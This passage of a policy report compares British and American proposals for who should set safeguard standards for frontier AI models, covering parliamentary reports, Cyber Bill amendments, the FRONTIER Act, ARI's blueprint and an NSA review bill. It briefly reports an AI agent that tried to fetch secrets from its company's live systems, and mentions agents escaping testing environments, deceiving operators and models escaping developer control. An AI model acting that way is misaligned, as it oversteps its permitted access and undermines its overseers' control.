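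The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent data and AI research organisation, would give the regulator more of the decision. It published its report on 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so its case did not depend on that attack. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identifies harms.

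A regulator with the power to set conditions for release could specify safeguards. For example, it could require a developer to have account monitoring in place to detect signs of a planned cyberattack before offering a model to the public. The regulator could write one set of conditions for every developer or negotiate them model by model. General conditions would let companies know in advance what they had to build, while conditions for each model would fit the evidence better but be harder for rivals or the public to compare. The institute complains that AISI has built world-class technical capacity that is disconnected from regulatory action, so AISI can identify a risk without anybody having to prevent it.

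The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, reported in September. The committee is concerned about people who are subject to automated decisions without knowing it or being able to challenge them, as well as about dangerous models. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for one bill covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the law. The committee says existing UK law applies mainly when someone uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users more than designers.

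This regulator would write codes of practice and transparency requirements and could impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Every company in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence against unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier obligations where the risk is greater. Some uses, such as subliminal techniques, would be illegal, and the public would be consulted on the details.

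A regulator with this remit could set frontier safeguards in a code, since developers sit at the top of the supply chain. But the bans concern uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and don't help an official decide how well a company must protect its model weights. The regulator would also have to oversee both software that makes decisions about individuals and models that might help an attacker break into a power station. A single regulator would avoid gaps between sectors, which is the human rights committee's main reason for wanting one, but it would have to divide its attention between frontier safeguards and many other subjects.

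### Attempts to use the Cyber Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, touches on AI. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update 2018 regulations that require energy companies, hospitals and other essential services to protect their computer systems. Members of both Houses have tried to add wider AI powers to it.

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed what the press called a "kill switch". According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the Secretary of State could have ordered a British data centre or an AI system to shut down if it posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. They could have challenged an order in the High Court, and would have had to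 take steps to reduce the risk before restarting. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but the government rejected it.

The amendment would have required operators of data centres in Britain to build in a means of shutdown and to monitor for incidents. These requirements would not have applied to a model running in Virginia, even if the people using it were in Leeds.

Peers concentrated on AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko cited the Hugging Face attack when he put forward three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Baroness Kidron's amendments, in a House of Lords paper from August, would have included AI products in the bill's definition of digital services and given AISI a formal say in whether a service endangers public safety. Lord Birt proposed replacing the several existing cyber regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government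 rejected a single regulator.

### What the government has offered

In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's policy at Imperial College London on 12 October. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though no law required them to comply. His plans for the government's own defences were more definite and included using frontier models to find weaknesses in public systems. Infosecurity Magazine adds that he promised amendments to the Cyber Bill on identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses.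 The official press release, as summarised in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), was more cautious and said only that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also feared that any reporting duty would fall on the operators of essential services, the victims of an attack, and not on the companies whose models carried it out.

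A week later the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Secondary legislation means detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act, usually with less parliamentary debate than a bill receives.

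Commentators disagree about how much the clause would allow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and order developers to run tests, with sanctions for companies that refuse. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, thinks the clause is too weak. He writes in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Both could be right if officials can use the power only after an incident, but can then inspect and test to explain it. Smith was arguing against the clause and Miller for a stricter one, so each had a reason to emphasise different parts of it.

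Neither account describes a power to specify safeguards. On both accounts, a company would violate the clause by refusing to provide information or allow tests, but could comply fully while running a model with poor protections. The clause therefore resembles the EU's powers to request information and evaluate models, but not the Commission's power to order mitigation.

The later regulations could change this. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), the bill allows regulators to designate a company as a "critical supplier" if a disruption to its services would have a significant impact on the economy or society, and regulations will set such suppliers' duties. Smith argues that a developer could fall into this category because an energy company or data centre uses its model. If so, ministers could perhaps require it to protect its weights or monitor its agents. This would be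 an awkward way to regulate frontier AI, because the test is how badly a disruption would affect Britain. A developer whose model can help design a pathogen might never qualify if no essential service relies on that model.

The bill has not yet become law. MPs debated it again in late November, after the Lords had added the provisions on AI agents. Miller reports that when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the new clause would capture, he replied that he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses remains voluntary, which Miller thinks is a mistake because they give the earliest warning. In one near miss, HelmGuard's defences stopped one of the company's own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from its live systems.

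| Proposal | Who would define the requirement | What it could cover | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Ministers, on AISI's evidence | Acceptable risks and safeguards, from training onwards | The regulator pauses training, blocks release or suspends the service |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The regulator | Access for testing and conditions for release | The regulator intervenes |
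| Human rights committee | The regulator, through codes of practice | The whole supply chain, graded by risk | Sanctions |
| Sobel's amendment (rejected) | The Secretary of State, in an emergency | Data centres and AI systems in Britain | Shutdown until the operator takes mitigation measures |
| Government's Cyber Bill clause | Ministers, partly in later regulations | Information, inspection and testing | Sanctions for refusing to comply, on Smith's account |

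On 30 November Burnham used stronger language than Narayan had. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 next year, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the compact would commit them to human control over AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

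This lets AISI help draft standards without a change in the law. But the standards are for discussion between governments, and Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

### Foreign developers, early access and investment

One obstacle to a British standard is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". But Britain could regulate them as the EU does, by attaching duties to the sale of a model in its market. A regulator could realistically stop OpenAI from offering a hosted service to British customers, because the company controls who can use it.

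Pausing a training run in Texas would be much harder. The regulator could threaten to keep the finished model off the British market, but a company might accept that loss. Google DeepMind is based in London, so it is more exposed to British law than its rivals, and a strict rule on training could encourage it to move the work abroad. Open-weight models are harder still to control, since a ban would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. For these reasons the Committee wants an international convention as well as a domestic law, but says negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

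Critics also warn that companies would launch their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but they cannot be the result of a statute on frontier models, because Britain doesn't have one. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect such a statute might have, though a rough one, because the EU's other digital laws probably account for part of it. Even a short delay matters for cybersecurity, because defenders need the best models as soon as attackers have them.

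The figures on investment are less useful. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that found a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion, but no proposal here would plausibly cause a delay that long. The Committee counters that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. The £400 billion figure comes from OECD estimates of AI's effect on productivity and does not isolate the effect of regulation. The MPs also hope Britain can export its expertise in testing models, which seems more plausible if the law creates customers for it at home.

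Ministers seem most concerned that the proposals could jeopardise AISI's early access to American models. In September more than 20 countries supported a Finnish declaration calling for compulsory testing before release, but Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suggested that the government wanted to stay in step with Washington partly to protect AISI's access, Nation.Cymru reports. He urged it to sign anyway and broker an agreement with the United States, arguing that both countries already test models before release and could make this compulsory without adding much to companies' burden. But the Trump administration blocked that access for a time this year even though Britain had no frontier AI law, so deferring to Washington has not made it secure.

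## Which American proposals would have federal officials write the standards?

The United States has no federal statute that sets safeguards for frontier models either. Since June 2026, members of Congress, companies and campaigners have proposed at least eight plans to change federal oversight of these models. Most would require developers to write safety frameworks and have somebody else check them, as Illinois does. Only a few would let federal officials decide what the frameworks must contain, and the plan that would give them the most authority to do so comes from a campaign group.

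### What the White House asks for now

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so no agency could rely on it to impose a safeguard.

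The executive order's binding instructions concern the government's own computers. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA must issue directives on defending federal systems, but companies may choose whether to join a new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

Even this order almost failed. In *Oversight by Invitation*, Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount that Trump called off an earlier signing ceremony by phone with hours to go, saying such an order "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China. Their subtitle calls the version he eventually signed "sixty days lighter", which suggests that the earlier draft asked for 90 days of access.

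On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves the companies to define the safeguards. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

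The administration has nevertheless stopped particular models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, alleges that it does so regularly and on "unspecified criteria". This gives companies that dislike regulation a reason to want a statute. Several of the plans below would limit officials as well as developers.

### Plans that leave the content to developers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish frameworks based on risk thresholds they set themselves, much as the state laws require. The penalty would be much heavier than under the state laws, at up to $1 million a day.

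The draft would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary. Its only real power over companies would be to certify independent verification organizations, the private auditors that every large developer would have to hire. CAISI could refuse an auditor whose methods it thought too lax. But Cybersecurity Dive describes the audits as checks on compliance with the transparency requirements, so a developer could pass with weak safeguards if it described them accurately.

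OpenAI published a blueprint in the same month. It appears to be the framework discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The framework's main feature is a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release even if the results were bad, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier labs and a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

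Under that framework, the main deterrent would be liability for severe harm, because developers would get no blanket protection from it. A company that released a model after a poor CAISI result might later have to explain the decision to a jury. That prospect would give companies a reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and even $10 billion in damages would do little to help the victims of a pandemic.

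Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

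To stop the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that New York's law calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. If an evaluator found that a few hours' work could get past a model's refusals to help with pathogens, the judge could not halt the model for that alone, because the department would still have to show that the weakness created a near-term risk of catastrophe.

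Requiring a judge protects developers against an official who is mistaken or has a political grudge. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would obviously appeal to Anthropic, whose Mythos-class models the administration restricted in June. But nobody could order a moderate improvement to a mediocre safeguard, because the only remedy would be to halt the model, and only in an extreme case.

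### The FRONTIER Act gives officials part of the job

In July, Obernolte introduced a bill based on the draft's provisions on frontier models, with Trahan as co-author. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to issue "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The under secretary would have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and issue a final rule, which companies could challenge in court.

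The bill is unclear about how far these rules could go. They must "at a minimum" address every item on the bill's list of what a framework contains, but the list mostly covers information about what the developer does, including the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". An under secretary might only require companies to explain their thresholds more clearly, or might go further and require extra protection for any model that can substantially help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen. The words "minimum requirements" leave room for the broader reading. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a company challenging a demanding rule in court would cite that description.

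The bill also sets a general test of whether safeguards are adequate, which none of the three state laws does. The test applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each must retain a licensed auditor to assess whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

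This definition could permit a lot of danger. On the simplest reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the expected loss well, and the developer would usually have the most detailed argument for a high estimate of the benefits.

In practice, auditors would decide what the test requires. An organisation applying for a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and the under secretary may license it only after finding every element adequate. This part of the bill is therefore a form of endorsement, since the official approves benchmarks and methods drafted by the auditor. Two auditors could obtain approval for different benchmarks, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. To counter this, the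 bill requires the under secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified fall short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The emergency power would let officials specify safeguards more directly. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use without going to court first. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then appeal to a federal court, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so the Secretary could write "this model stays offline until its weights are secure against company insiders".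 That would be a safeguard standard for one developer, much like an order under Article 93 of the EU's Act.

The bill would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face too. Its definition of a reportable incident includes any "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum amount of harm, whereas lawyers could argue about whether the state definitions apply. One weakness is that the under secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power and spending above which the law applies. If more efficient methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

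Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Provisions dated 19 November would add corrective orders and an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The power to order corrections before a risk becomes imminent would give officials an option between publishing a rule and shutting down a model, and would move the bill considerably closer to a government-set standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

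### Standards from NIST

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to write the standards. Her six principles of 7 October do not yet have legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes them as calling for "proportionate safeguards and risk-management requirements", with closer review of systems that show dangerous capabilities or might improve themselves past their safety controls. The standards would have to address loss of control, agents that escape from testing environments, and open-source models.

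Government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, and that third parties might be better suited to test whether agents deceive their operators.

Earlier in 2026 Cantwell co-sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Her new plan would have federal officials write the standards, but it leaves open what happens to a developer that falls short. The aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal and would be settled in negotiations. The plan depends on them because NIST has traditionally published guidance that organisations are free to ignore. Without penalties, a detailed NIST standard might be better written than what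 CAISI can already produce, but it would still be voluntary.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released their own outline for a SAFE AI Act in November.

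### ARI's federal minimum

ARI's August blueprint would give officials the most control over general rules. Companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun a training run of 10^26 operations would still write their own frameworks. But a regulator would set minimum standards that every framework must meet, covering:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
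- cyberattacks;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

The regulator could add to this list but not shorten it. It would consult developers' published commitments, CAISI's analysis and independent research, then use its own judgment. Obligations would cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

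A developer might define its critical tier for biological weapons to cover only guidance for a trained virologist. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office would have to argue with the developer that this was too narrow. The regulator ARI proposes could set a rule in advance that every developer's critical tier must at least cover help for a biology student, and an examiner could then fail the developer's framework for breaking that rule.

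ARI separates *compliance* assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from *adequacy* assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Illinois' auditors mostly check compliance. Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do both at first, in standing teams modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The government would always judge adequacy itself, but private verifiers could take over some compliance work if a sound market for it ever develops. Their fees would pass through a fund that the regulator administers.

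Under ARI's proposal, a new cycle of standards could not lower the safety margin set by an earlier one. This rule would prevent changes like Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, and make lobbying for weaker rules less rewarding, but it could also preserve mistakes. Suppose the regulator required refusals to withstand ten hours of attack by a skilled tester, then learned that the test measured the wrong thing. ARI would allow different technical requirements, but someone would have to prove that the replacement was at least as protective, and the two tests might not be comparable.

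The blueprint is also hard on developers when evidence is unclear. If a company and the government disagree about whether a mitigation is adequate, ARI says development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. A company with a competitor two months behind could lose its lead before it won the argument, so examiners would have a lot of leverage even when they were wrong.

The emergency power in ARI's proposal is more restrained than the FRONTIER Act's. Senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI suggests either the Commerce Department or several agencies as the regulator, but doesn't choose between them. It would give the regulator the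 authority and duty to set safety levels, but doesn't propose what those levels should be.

### A review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act would give officials control over individual releases. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Gottheimer had said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the June order "lacks real teeth". MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems.

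The NSA would then examine each model for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. For a model submitted on 1 March 2027, the review would run as follows:

1. On 1 March the developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer has to wait before releasing it.
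2. By 31 March, day 30, the NSA either completes its review or extends it. If it completes the review and makes recommendations, the developer must generally carry them out before release.
3. By 30 April, day 60, an extended review must end. There is only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
4. If the government has not completed the required process by its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

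A "recommendation" under this bill is therefore close to an order. If the NSA found on day 25 that users could get past a model's refusals on pathogens in an afternoon, it could recommend better refusal training and closer monitoring of accounts, and the developer would normally have to do both. After a few such reviews, companies would know roughly what the NSA expected. Those expectations would amount to a common standard even if the Commerce regulations were vague, but rivals and the public might never see it because the agency does most of its work in secret.

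Release by default protects a developer from an agency that delays its application indefinitely, but it also makes safety depend on whether the agency has enough staff to finish its reviews on time. If five labs each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have between one and two reviews under way on an average day, and just over three if it extended them all. That seems manageable, but the workload could grow because the bill also requires a review after a substantial modification, and developers modify their models constantly. The strain on the NSA would depend heavily on how Commerce defined "substantial" and on whether the review period started before the developer had supplied everything the NSA needed. An overstretched agency might also issue sweeping recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing its chance to influence the release.

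OpenAI's blueprint seems to contain a similar deadline, but the two plans differ in what happens if the government finishes its review on time. CAISI could only report its findings, while the NSA could delay the release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A separate dispute is whether an intelligence agency or a civilian department should have the power to delay a release.

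The bill does much less about unreleased models. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to submit a model before its initial release or before deploying a modified version. An accident during a developer's own tests, like the July attack, could therefore happen before the NSA had seen the model.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Developers; CAISI's guidance is voluntary | Auditors certified by CAISI | Up to $1 million a day |
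| OpenAI blueprint, June | Mostly developers | CAISI and private assessors | Liability for severe harm; CAISI cannot block release |
| Anthropic draft bill | Developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge can halt a model in an extreme case |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers, subject to a Commerce under secretary's minimum requirements | Independent auditors, with licensed ones for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day; Commerce emergency orders, backed by up to $10 million a day |
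| Warner's SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST | A process led by NIST | Not yet known |
| Cantwell principles, October | NIST | Government, third-party testers and auditors | Civil or criminal penalties, still to be negotiated |
| ARI blueprint, August | A federal regulator sets minimum standards | Government examiners, later with private help | Penalties; emergency orders subject to a court |
| American AI Security Act, November | Commerce by regulation, and the NSA for each model | NSA | No release until the developer carries out recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |

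Some members of Congress would rather write safeguards into the statute themselves. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. According to Crowell & Moring, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go furthest, by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. A statute can specify a simple safeguard such as a shutdown switch well enough, but it is poorly suited to a refusal test that testers may need to revise every few months.

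### The coalition letter of 16 September

In September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate to demand standards written by government. ARI signed the letter and published it (ARI, 2026). The other signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The signatories cite the summer's incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

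The signatories mainly ask that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also want mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models before developers deploy them, either to customers or inside the company. They ask Congress to set a floor that states can exceed, and they call these requests the minimum for any federal framework.

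The June draft does not meet the letter's requests on who writes the standards and on state laws. The July FRONTIER Act partly meets the first request and does better on independent auditing, but it restricts the states. ARI's blueprint meets all the requests, which is unsurprising because ARI helped make them. The letter does not say which agency should write the standards, how strict they should be or what the penalties should be. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for a child-safety group and an organisation worried about extinction to both sign, but a bill has to settle them.

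### Why preemption divides the sponsors

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all, even where a company could obey both the federal and the state rules. Lawyers call both effects preemption.

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how the models are used. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. State attorneys general would still have helped enforce the federal rules.

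The FRONTIER Act replaced this with a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk for frontier models. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at the three state statutes, although the word "new" could be read as exempting laws already in force. The November rewrite would reportedly displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. ARI's version would have a similar effect, because meeting a federal duty would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

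Suppose Illinois decided in 2028 that its auditors should test whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough. The July text would prevent this, even if the under secretary had issued weak minimum requirements. Under the November rewrite or ARI's plan, Illinois could go ahead if its test was stricter than the federal one. The quality of a federal standard that acts as a ceiling therefore depends on the officials who write it, because states could not make up for a bad one.

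Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't sensibly build one model to satisfy fifty sets of rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, many in the industry and the Trump administration want preemption for that reason. The three existing frontier laws are so similar that complying with all of them is a small burden, so for now the argument is mainly about future laws. It could become stronger soon, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November and that states may move faster than Congress.

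Opposition to preemption comes from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", and the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the June draft's preemption clause a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful on balance.

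Preemption was part of the bargain between Obernolte and Trahan. Republicans could accept federal duties in exchange for fewer state rules, and Democrats could give up some state power to get those duties. A clause that removes only weaker state laws gives the industry very little, because developers would still face every stricter rule. That may explain why Obernolte has not signed on to the rewrite, and Trahan may now advance it without him. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that when the two released the draft in June, they said policy on such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it.

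### The new Congress and the veto

The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be more favourable to binding rules. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so her principles have a much better chance of becoming a bill. Members will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act, because bills lapse at the end of each Congress. Democrats have not settled which committee should lead on AI. Some incoming chairs oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

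Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans if they all voted together. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours much stricter rules, thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto would be far harder, because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes at present, given Trump's opposition to binding regulation, and he fears that a bill weak enough to win them would not be especially useful.

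Trump might sign a modest bill, particularly one that overrode state laws. But Trahan's party and the coalition reject the preemption clause most likely to win his signature, so she would face a difficult choice. A bill giving officials general power to write safeguard standards seems unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless another incident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans.

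Narrower measures have better prospects. Wiblin suggests that whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reporting and shutdown switches might attract majorities large enough to override a veto. He also thinks Congress could require companies to secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. Under such a law, Congress could define at least one safeguard itself or direct an agency to do so. Both parties already want stronger protection in this area.

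Congress could also put provisions into bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin's first choice for such a provision is proper funding for CAISI. More money would let CAISI test more models and publish better guidance, but developers would still not have to follow it unless Congress gave CAISI or another body the power to require it.

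## How specific could a government-set standard be, and how would it keep up?

Officials with the power to set a safeguard standard still have to decide how specific to make it. Most of the plans in Brussels, London and Washington defer this decision to a code, a regulator or a later rule. A vague standard gives much of the decision back to developers, but a specific one may be wrong from the start or outdated within a few months.

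### One safeguard in three forms

Officials can write a requirement as a principle, an outcome test or a prescribed measure. A principle states a goal, such as keeping a risk acceptably low, and leaves the developer to work out how to meet it. An outcome test sets a test that the safeguard must pass, whatever technique the developer uses. A prescribed measure names the technique the developer must use. For a car, these might be "protect the passengers", "keep the force on a dummy below this level in a crash at this speed" and "fit airbags".

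Here is how an official might use each form to write the same safeguard, protection against the use of a model to make biological weapons. The wording is only illustrative.

| Form | What the requirement could say | What an inspector would check | How a weak safeguard could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reduce to an acceptable level the risk that the model helps anyone make a biological weapon | Whether the developer's reasoning and evidence are sound | The developer persuades the regulator that a high risk is acceptable |
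| Outcome test | Skilled testers, with stated tools and access, must fail to get substantial help with a confidential set of dangerous tasks within a stated number of hours | The result of the trial | The developer prepares for that particular trial, or is lucky |
| Prescribed measure | Remove specified biological data before training, and screen every request and answer with an automated filter | Whether the measures are in place | The developer installs a poor filter |

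Prescribed measures are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can confirm fairly quickly that a filter is running. But a developer can follow the instruction without achieving its purpose. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that removing hazardous data before training was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has downloaded the model. A developer could obey a rule to filter its data and still release a model whose dangerous abilities a user might restore.

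### The 2024 case for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument about which form of requirement suits a frontier AI regulator. It places requirements on a spectrum from principles to specific rules. Outcome tests fall somewhere between, although the paper mostly groups "performance-based" regulation with principles.

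They propose that policymakers first decide on an upper limit for how specific each requirement should be. That limit depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests diverge from the public's. Policymakers would then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. That choice depends on how often the requirement will need updating and, for each body, what expertise it has, how slow it is to make updates, whose interests it serves, and whether anyone above it can overrule it.

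Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list it published ahead of the first AI safety summit. Their answers varied a lot:

- **Reporting to government** could be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.
- **Security of model weights** belonged in the middle. AI-specific attacks were poorly understood, but national security agencies already knew a lot about stopping spies.
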